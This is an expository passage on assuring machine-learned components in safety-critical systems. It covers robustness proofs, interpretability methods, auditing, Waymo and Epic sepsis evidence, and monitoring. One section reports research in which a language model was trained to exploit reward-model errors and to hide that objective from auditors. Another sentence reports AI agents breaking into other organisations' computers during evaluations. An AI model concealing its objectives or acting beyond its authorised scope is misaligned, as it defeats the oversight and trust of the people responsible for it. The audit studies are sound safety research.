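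Nobody can try every noisy copy, so p has to be estimated from a sample. If σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of 100,000 sampled copies get the label "pedestrian", then p is at least 0.989 with 99.9% confidence, which gives R ≈ 0.57. The guarantee is probabilistic because the sample has up to a 0.1% chance of being misleading. It also applies only to the voting procedure, not to the original network run once on the original image.

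In tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues used a network that normally classifies about 76% of images correctly. With σ at 0.25, the voting procedure classified 67% correctly, and 49% were both correctly classified and certified to a distance of 0.5. Increasing σ to 1 allowed them to certify 12% of images to a distance of 3, but accuracy fell to 44%.

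Even a distance of 0.5 is small. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing each one by a third of a brightness level adds up to that distance. The procedure is also slow. A car that took 100 votes on each image, at ten images a second, would have to run the network 1,000 times a second, and certifying each label would take far more votes.

### What these proofs leave open

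A robustness proof shows that a label is stable, but not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamppost, a verifier may prove that it will make the same mistake in slightly different light. Researchers can exclude such cases from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels of their test images, but a car on the road has no such labels to check against.

The proofs also cover only small changes to particular images. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart from a moving car usually differ by more than two brightness levels at many pixels, so a proof about the first rarely covers the second. One set of questions in the 2026 competition allowed the camera to move, but only by tiny amounts, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Engineers need a pedestrian detector to be robust to changes in pose, clothing and weather,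 and nobody has a formula for the images these produce.

Researchers have tried to get round this with a second network that generates images. In one set of questions, the generator takes an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, along with two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and produces a camera image for the steering network. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 questions about it. The proofs cover every position and heading in the stated ranges, which is much closer to what a safety engineer wants. But they concern generated images, so someone still has to show that real camera images don't differ in important ways.

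Rounding causes a further problem. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, while computers store numbers to a limited precision. With about seven significant digits, a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. A proof about real numbers can therefore fail to hold for the program that runs, and the network's output may change when developers move it to another computer.

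Jia and Rinard (2020) used this weakness in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* to find inputs that changed a network's label even though a verifier had reported that none existed. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that, because of rounding, their own program can't guarantee soundness either. Some newer tools, including PyRAT, which came third in 2026, allow for rounding in their calculations, at least when they run on an ordinary processor.

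Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so in principle one tool could prove a condition while another received credit for refuting it. The organisers now require the input to obey the limits exactly, and they run the network themselves on a fixed version of the software. They note that borderline results may still change with another version.

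For assurance, proof is most useful for small networks with meaningful inputs. For a large perception network, it can show that a particular kind of small disturbance does no harm to the network's output on particular images. An engineer can't turn this into a failure rate without knowing how often inputs in use fall within the proved regions, and camera images probably almost never do.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

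*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee about their effects on the world. The guarantee needs three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

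For a car, the world model would include braking distances and the ways pedestrians can move. It doesn't have to be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the necessary detail depends on the specification and the use, and that the model can err on the side of caution. For example, it could allow every pedestrian to change direction at any moment and sprint. But it should cover all the effects that matter to the specification. For a car that steers by camera, these effects depend on how the network responds to every scene it might encounter.

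Engineers can already produce such proofs on a small scale. The 2026 competition included a controller for a simulated quadrotor, a four-rotor drone. The world model was a small network that imitated the drone's motion, and the specification was a condition for stable flight. Two tools settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. However, because the world model was itself learned, the proofs apply only to its approximation of the drone's motion. To extend them to a real drone, engineers would have to establish how much its motion can differ from the model's.

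The gap between model and world is also the critics' main concern. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative" because they doubt that engineers can yet understand such a system's context and requirements well enough to rule out faults. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the most worrying threats involve biological and social processes too complex to model, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions precisely enough. On this view, a verifier might prove an AI system's plan harmless in the model, but the plan could still harm people through an effect the model leaves out.

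A cautious model is only a partial solution. If it includes everything that might happen, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful action, just as a guard that assumes the worst would never let a car start moving. Excluding some events from the model requires evidence that they can't happen, which has to come from measurement and experience because a proof can't test its own assumptions.

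The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to pursuing the proposal through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at its launch. Verifiers have also improved. A new format for stating conditions, introduced to the competition in 2026, allows one condition to refer to several networks, which helps when the world model is also a network. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the tool that came second, in two months with an AI coding agent. It settled 3,108 questions and received no penalties, which gives some support to the hope that AI will greatly reduce the work of proving.

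These advances mainly help with the verifier. Even with proofs that are easier to obtain, a car's developers would still need a world model that describes which camera images a street can produce.

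## Evidence from inside the network

A verifier can prove properties of a network without anyone knowing how the network works. Some researchers instead study a network's weights and the intermediate values it computes to find out what each part does. If they could do this for a whole network, reviewers could examine it much as they examine written code. This would provide the understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby require but say learned components do not offer.

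People who write safety cases already recognise evidence from inside the network. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven families of evidence, alongside tests, formal methods, expert judgement and others. But it says that nobody can interpret the internal mechanisms of large networks in causal terms, so developers can't fully rely on arguments that require an understanding of each component.

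### Explanations for pilots and for engineers

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. Issue 02 of its concept paper separates explanations for people who use a system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, from explanations for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. EASA is using this guidance as the basis for its formal rules.

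Suppose a system recommends diverting to another airport. The pilot needs to learn within seconds that there is a thunderstorm at her destination, so she can judge whether diverting makes sense. An engineer who studies the recommendation later may want to know why the network ranked this airport above a nearer one, and whether it would do so again if the wind were different.

An explanation given to the pilot can support a claim about the pilot and the system together, namely that she will reject bad recommendations, but someone has to measure the effect. If pilots reject 40% of bad recommendations without an explanation and 60% with one, the explanation cuts the number they follow by a third. A plausible explanation may instead persuade pilots to follow more bad recommendations.

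Explanations for engineers could support claims about the network itself. EASA wants them to clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviours. It concedes that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough. But it considers explanations impractical without learning assurance, so they would supplement the development records and tests rather than replace them. EASA calls its suggested methods illustrative and expects them to change as research progresses.

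### Arguing that a system is interpretable enough

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a reusable argument that developers can insert into a larger assurance case. The argument's main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The paper illustrates the pattern with a DeepMind system that uses two networks to diagnose eye disease. The first turns a retinal scan into a tissue map, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral.

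| Part of the argument | What developers have to show | The eye-disease system |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The explanation is of the right type and faithful to how the system works | The two steps resemble the way clinicians reach a diagnosis |
| Context | The right people get it when and where they need it | Clinicians see the map in the clinic, with each diagnosis |
| Format | Those people can understand it | Clinicians already work with tissue maps |

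Ward and Habli point out that neither network has been explained. A clinician can compare the map with the scan and may notice the first network's mistakes, but the map doesn't show how the second network used it to reach a diagnosis. The argument therefore supports a claim about how the system divides up the task, but it gives an assessor little reason to rely on either network.

Faithfulness is the hardest part to establish. Ward and Habli warn that an explanation can match a network's outputs closely and still mislead people, partly because different explanations can match equally well. For example, if nearly all the pedestrians in a test set are on zebra crossings, "the network detects people" and "the network detects upright shapes near white stripes" predict almost the same outputs, and only pedestrians away from a crossing would reveal the difference. *The Role of Explainability in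 Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) likewise concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but can't establish safety by themselves.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels that matter most to a network's output. If S is the network's score for "pedestrian", the simplest map shows

∂S/∂x

for every pixel value x, or how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Training uses the same calculus, but with slopes for the weights instead of the pixels. A variant called guided backpropagation discards negative slopes as it works back through the network's ReLUs. Another, GradCAM, uses slopes at a late layer.

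A saliency map can neatly outline a pedestrian even if the network didn't recognise her by her shape. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps each time. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explains the trained network should change. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

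The simple slope maps and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Some other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, which adds up slopes over progressively stronger versions of the image, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the signs of the values had changed. An edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, produced very similar pictures. An assessor looking at a guided backpropagation map might therefore see a neat outline of a pedestrian whether or not the network could detect one.

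A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argues that the choice of task can distort a method's result on these checks. In its experiment, each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight a different object for each network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. But the paper adds that the correct map is generally unknown, so a pass rules out only one way a method can be useless.

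No single method has replaced saliency maps, and EASA still lists them among its examples, but researchers now check them more carefully. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) includes the randomisation tests in its review of evaluation methods, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts these tests to object detectors, the kind of network used to find pedestrians.

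Even a faithful saliency map shows only where the important pixels are, not what the network does with them. It can still help engineers find faults. If the map for a pedestrian detector highlights the white stripes of a crossing, an engineer can test the detector on people away from crossings.

### Features and circuits

To find out what a network does with the pixels, researchers look at its activations, the numbers its units output while it processes an input. It would be convenient if each unit responded to one thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many units. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large collection of patterns and rewrites the activations a as a sum of a few of them:

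a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + remainder

Each d is a pattern, and each c is the strength of the corresponding pattern on this input. Researchers label a pattern, for example as "wheel", by looking at the inputs on which it is strong. The remainder is the part that the collection of patterns does not reproduce.

The label is only a hypothesis, because a pattern can be strong whenever a wheel is present and still have no effect on the output. Researchers test the label by setting the pattern's strength to zero, or raising it, while the network runs, and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. If removing the "wheel" pattern makes a detector miss bicycles but not pedestrians, the label has some support.

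A circuit is a group of connected parts that carry out a step of the computation. To test an account of a circuit, researchers remove parts of it, usually by replacing their activations with zeros or averages. If a part is irrelevant according to the account, removing it should make no difference.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for very small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Each network has about 8,300 weights and has to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The 151 networks they trained, each from a different random starting point, had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

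The explanation has two steps. First, the network gives each number a weight, called "attention", which is about 3.4 times as large as the weight for a number one smaller. Given 50, 49, 20 and 3, it puts about 77% of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49. Second, another part of the network copies the numbers to the output in proportion to the attention they receive, so 50 gets the highest score.

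If this is right, the order of the numbers shouldn't matter. Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on order, and average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. They also found that copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, although inputs made up entirely of such numbers are only about 0.01% of the total.

### From an explanation to a proof

An intervention shows what happens only on the inputs tested. Gross and colleagues wanted a guarantee about a network's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. Running the network on every input would give a proof, but this quickly becomes impossible as networks grow. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof by showing which differences between inputs can be ignored.

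For example, one of their proofs checks only simplified inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. They showed that if a network of this design is right on every simplified version of an input, it is also right on the input itself. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the proof has to assume that this part does as much damage as possible.

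| Proof | Calculations | Values left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's division into parts | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

The third column gives the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is correct. Testing every input provides no explanation, so a billion values remain, one for each possible answer to each input.

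Such a proof gives an assessor an upper limit on the failure rate over a whole set of inputs, which proofs about small changes to an image do not. But the limit is loose. The second proof shows that the network fails on at most 4.7% of inputs, while the real rate is about 0.08%. Testing would give a tighter limit here. If a network failed two of 3,000 random tests, engineers could claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.2%.

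The proofs also measure how good an explanation is. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of similar length tended to give tighter guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A developer who claims to understand a network could in principle be asked what accuracy she can prove using her explanation.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger networks is that errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues simplified three of the matrices in the attention calculation separately, and each simplification was close to the original. But they had to assume that the three errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large for the guarantee to be useful. In a network with 50 layers, if each layer could at worst double an error, the limit would grow by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.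 The real errors might mostly cancel out, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do. They suggest reasoning about typical errors instead of the worst case, though this would give up the certainty of a proof.

Their networks also lack some standard parts of larger transformers, and their task has an exact specification. Nobody could state the theorem to be proved for a pedestrian detector, even with a perfect account of how the network works.

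### Searching for a hidden objective

Inspection may be more practical when people are looking for a particular kind of fault. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this by planting a fault in a large language model and asking other researchers to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

The planted fault was a tendency to exploit errors in reward models, which developers train to imitate human ratings and then use to score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. They first trained the language model on made-up articles and papers that described these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

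The resulting model also exploited the other five, and new ones that it encountered only in the text of a request. This suggested that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever reward models favour. The researchers use "objective" to mean behaviour consistent with a goal across many settings, including ones outside the training. They also trained the model not to reveal the objective when questioned.

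Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to the model's internals and a representative sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model requests and read its replies, and it did not find the objective. This team was included to check that the objective was reasonably well hidden.

This was a success for auditing, but it is weaker evidence for inspecting internals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on the training data. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active on the incriminating documents. Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler search of the data could have produced the same result, but that some other uses of autoencoders beat this search. They acknowledge that the game may have been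 unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because a small part of the data described the errors explicitly. If a harmful tendency came from millions of ordinary documents, the data would contain no such descriptions to find.

The fourth team's failed search shows that not finding a fault doesn't prove a model has none. Its members could have honestly reported that they found nothing wrong, even though the model had a fault. The organisers knew about the fault only because they had put it there.

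### How often searches succeed

Interpreting a clean audit requires knowing how often auditors find a fault that is present. One model and four teams are too few to establish that rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of a 70-billion-weight language model. They varied the training to make 56 models and trained all of them not to confess to the planted behaviour.

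An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses at the behaviour it was looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool has a second model write many varied openings of a text for the audited model to continue, and it doesn't use the network's internals.

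Tools that use the models' internals did less well. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. One tool meant to push models towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

These figures depend partly on the agent, which ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored, mistook for noise or failed to turn into a correct guess. A stronger agent or a human expert might do better with the same tools.

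Still, the figures give a rough idea of how much a clean result should reassure an assessor. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and that auditors would find it 58% of the time. (They would also have to check each guess, since an agent that must make ten guesses will always report something.) If they find nothing, the chance falls to

0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

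The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of investigations on the easiest group of models, and at that rate the chance would fall to 1.5%. Both results are useful, but they fall far short of the confidence that critical systems need. The calculation also assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody has shown.

### Finding faults and ruling them out

An investigator can find a fault while understanding very little of the network. Once she suspects that a model favours whatever reward models favour, she can ask it for recipes and count how many include chocolate, without knowing how it does unrelated tasks such as translating French.

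To claim that a network has no such fault, she must explain every part of it that could affect the output, or limit the harm that the unexplained parts could do. Gross and colleagues did this for a network of 8,300 weights, and even at that size the short proofs gave loose limits.

Explaining most of a network's behaviour isn't enough when failures have to be rare. Suppose a pedestrian detector must miss fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, and engineers have an explanation of the detector that correctly predicts its output on 99% of images. The remaining 1% is a hundred times the permitted miss rate, so it could easily contain enough misses to break the limit. It may well contain most of the misses, because an explanation based on typical images is most likely to go wrong on unusual ones.

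The same difficulty applies to EASA's wish for explanations that help show a network has no unintended behaviours. Saliency maps and the other methods it lists can reveal such a behaviour, but they can't show that there are no others. Engineers can use what the methods reveal to choose further tests, and cases where the explanation doesn't match what the network does are a good place to start.

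## Evidence from service

A car in daily use encounters people, weather and road layouts at their real-world frequency, including combinations that nobody thought to test. Service can also reveal harms that the developers never listed and that a count of collisions would miss. For example, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

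Evidence from service usually concerns the whole system. Suppose one car's detector misses one pedestrian in 100, and the rest of the car fails to compensate for one in 10,000 of those misses. In another car, the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the rest of the car fails to compensate for one in 100 of those misses. Both cars hit one pedestrian in a million, so their crash records can't show which has the better detector.

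### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the latest peer-reviewed comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these collisions with injuries (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with airbag deployments (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and no crash type was significantly more common.

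Kusano and several of his co-authors work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. The crash reports come from a federal database, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Waymo has since extended its figures to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table compares injury crashes, by type, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
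|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes fell least because a carefully driven car can still be hit from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh et al., 2026) found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

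### What the comparison depends on

The human benchmark comes from police reports, and people don't report every crash. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82% lower.

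The comparison also depends on where and when people drive. Waymo uses human crashes from the same counties and kinds of road, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, also adjusted for the time of day. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., when the taxis are still busy. If people drove at the same times and places as Waymo's cars, their crash rates would be 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall average. Compared with this adjusted benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles (interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%).

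The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison with human drivers. Operators must report even slight contact, so the researchers counted only the crashes they judged a human driver would have reported to the police. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive gives for human drivers.

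The average combines very different results from different cities. Collision Repair Mag reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Austin had a 4% increase, but Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there, so one crash more or less would have changed the result completely.

Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons, because a driverless taxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes in the federal data involved an unoccupied car. Among crashes above a minimum severity, someone was hurt in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. The figure was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

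Jang's figures are about how serious a crash is once it has happened, so they don't mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage disappears. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%, so empty seats probably don't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data omit vehicles that weren't touched. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo taxi and hits a wall, the taxi's part in the crash doesn't appear in the comparison.

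### What the record supports

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, estimated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

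Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to the first figure, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and killed a person in another car. If every fatal crash counts regardless of fault, as in Waymo's comparisons, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one such crash and 580 million with two. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

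It reports deaths and serious injuries together instead. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. With so few events, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

The record supports the claim that Waymo's taxis have fewer injury crashes, and fewer serious ones, per mile than the average human driver on surface streets in these cities. It doesn't yet support claims about deaths, freeways or snow. The average driver is also an easier standard than a sober and attentive one. Even 3 crashes against 58 is about a twentieth of the human rate, while Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want a hundredth or a thousandth.

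None of these claims is about a learned component. Waymo's cars combine several kinds of sensor, and remote staff give them extra information in confusing situations. Any of these could have compensated for mistakes by the perception networks.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can sometimes measure a learned component's accuracy directly, because their records eventually show whether its predictions were right. Hundreds of hospitals used patient-record software from the American company Epic with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors and nurses could receive an alert when a patient's score passed a threshold.

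Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

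At the threshold used in the study, the model would have raised alerts for 18% of patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. The two sides had also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap. But a hospital that relied on the published figure would have had no warning that the model might do this badly on its own patients.

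Epic revised the model in 2022. STAT reported that the company adopted a more common definition of sepsis onset, recommended training the model on each hospital's own data, and made it depend less on whether doctors had already ordered antibiotics. Such orders are a strong predictor of sepsis but of little use for early warning, because the doctor already suspects an infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in the original model, whose AUC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay but 0.53 when they used scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

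Claims based on pre-release evaluation can also be wrong because the test setup failed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers during evaluations. These incidents show that such claims depend on whether the test environment confines the agent and whether testers have considered the actions it might take. The incidents can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they aren't a random sample from a known number of runs.

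### Warning signs before an accident

Serious accidents are too rare to give early warning, so engineers also monitor smaller claims in the assurance case. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that shows whether such a claim still holds. UL 4600 has extensive requirements for these indicators.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that must not hit pedestrians. A lesser claim might be that it keeps at least one metre away from them. A violation of this lesser claim injures nobody, but too many violations suggest that something is wrong with the car or its safety argument.

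Suppose the developers expect one violation per 1,000 encounters, and each car has 2,000 encounters a month. A car would average two violations a month. If one car has ten in a month, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. Flagging cars at eight violations instead of ten would detect faults sooner but cause more false alarms. In a fleet of 1,000 healthy cars, about one car a month would reach eight by chance, while one would reach ten about every 20 months.

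The whole fleet of 1,000 cars should have about 2,000 violations a month, or two per car. If the total rises to 2,400, the average car has 2.4, so no single car looks suspicious. But chance alone would normally change the total by less than 100, so engineers would look for a common cause, such as a software update or a new district with narrow pavements, and correct the system or its assurance case.

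The indicator can undercount violations if the car measures distance with the same detector it uses to avoid people. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the car may pass within half a metre of her and record no violation. Engineers need a second source of data, such as people who review a random sample of recordings. They could then also count how often the detector missed someone the reviewers found. This count measures the learned component itself, and it could support some assurance credit even though the crash record can't.

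The number of violations also doesn't directly give a collision rate. If violations double, the danger might have doubled, or more people might only be stepping towards slow cars at crossings. Accident counts are still needed as a "lagging" indicator, to check whether these early warnings predict harm.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A learned component can get worse in use without any visible fault, because its inputs can change while the computer keeps working normally. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes monitors that look for such drift. For example, a monitor might compare this month's retinal photographs with the training images and find that the new ones are darker. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic production or over long periods.

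Drift monitors need many inputs to detect a change, so they detect it too late to help the first patients affected. A detector of unfamiliar inputs instead checks each input as it arrives. The simplest kind rejects an image if the network's highest score for any label is low. Others compare the network's internal values with those it produced on the training images, or try to reconstruct the image, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did.

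Researchers test these detectors on a mix of familiar images and images of things the network never learned. They often report the AUC, here the chance that the detector rates an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods on a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. On images very different from the training data, the ASH method had an AUC of about 96%, compared with 85% for the simplest method. On new objects that resembled the familiar ones, ASH reached only 78% and the simplest method 76%.

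A detector with an AUC of 78% still makes many errors. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width and it wrongly rejects 5% of familiar images, it will catch only about 29% of unfamiliar ones. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it will raise about 29 correct alarms and nearly 5,000 false ones in 100,000 images, too many for a car to brake at every alarm.

The results were even worse when Zhang and colleagues included familiar objects in an altered form, such as blurred photographs or drawings. A good network should recognise many of these, but the detectors tended to reject them too. Cars face this kind of change whenever it rains. A network can also be right about an unfamiliar object, as SMIRK's rejections of the construction worker showed. These detectors are therefore better suited to selecting images for engineers to examine later than to judging whether a car can trust its perception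 of each image.

### What survives retraining

Operators keep changing their software, and a service record describes only the versions that produced it. Waymo mostly combines the miles from all its releases. It explains that smaller groups would give less certain results, and that studies of emergency braking often combine several manufacturers. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose older versions drove 200 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, and a new version with twice that rate drives 20 million. The combined rate rises only from 0.60 to 0.65.

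Waymo therefore uses a separate set of tests and a safety case, not the crash record, to decide beforehand whether a new release is safe enough.

Developers can build confidence in some conventional systems gradually, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. For a small fleet's first year, they might need confidence in only 100,000 hours without a failure. If reviewers are already 95% sure that the software has no faults, 10,000 hours of testing can provide that confidence. The first year's experience then supports a claim about a larger fleet in the second. Phil Koopman objects that early users face more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but consider bootstrapping ethical as long as the risk is acceptable from the start.

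Bootstrapping is much harder to justify for a learned component. Without the reviewers' confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 9% chance that a system with 10,000 failure-free hours will run another 100,000 without failing. An update also makes it less safe to assume that the future will resemble the past.

One way to carry evidence across an update is to run both versions on the same inputs. If A is the old version and B the new one, then

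P(B fails) ≤ P(A fails) + P(B fails where A was right)

Engineers already have an estimate of the first term, A's miss rate, from its record. To estimate the second, the rate at which B misses pedestrians that A detects, they need to examine only the inputs on which the two versions disagree. Suppose A misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the engineers replay a million recorded encounters that were not used to train B. The versions disagree on 500 of them, and reviewers who examine only those find 20 in which B missed someone A had detected. B's miss rate is then at most about 0.00010 + 0.00002 = 0.00012.

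An average score can hide these new errors, because B may correct more old mistakes than it adds. Yan and colleagues (2021) call the new errors "negative flips" in *Positive-Congruent Training* and train new versions to avoid them. Operators can also run B in "shadow mode", where it receives live images while A still controls the car. This tests B in current conditions instead of on old recordings.

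Both methods work well for a detector, since its output doesn't change the image it is processing. They work less well for software that chooses the car's actions. If B would have turned left where A went straight, the recording doesn't show the street B would have entered, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened next. They can therefore carry over evidence about a detector more easily than the crash record of the whole car. The old crash record still provides some prior confidence in the new version, but Zhao and colleagues calculate that even a small doubt about whether the new version is as good can require millions more miles of driving.

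## Combining the evidence in one argument

Tests, development records, proofs, inspection and service experience each leave gaps, so an engineer who wants to rely on a learned component has to combine them. In an assurance case, each piece of evidence supports a particular subclaim, so a reviewer can ask how an error in it would affect the conclusion.

### A small case for the pedestrian detector

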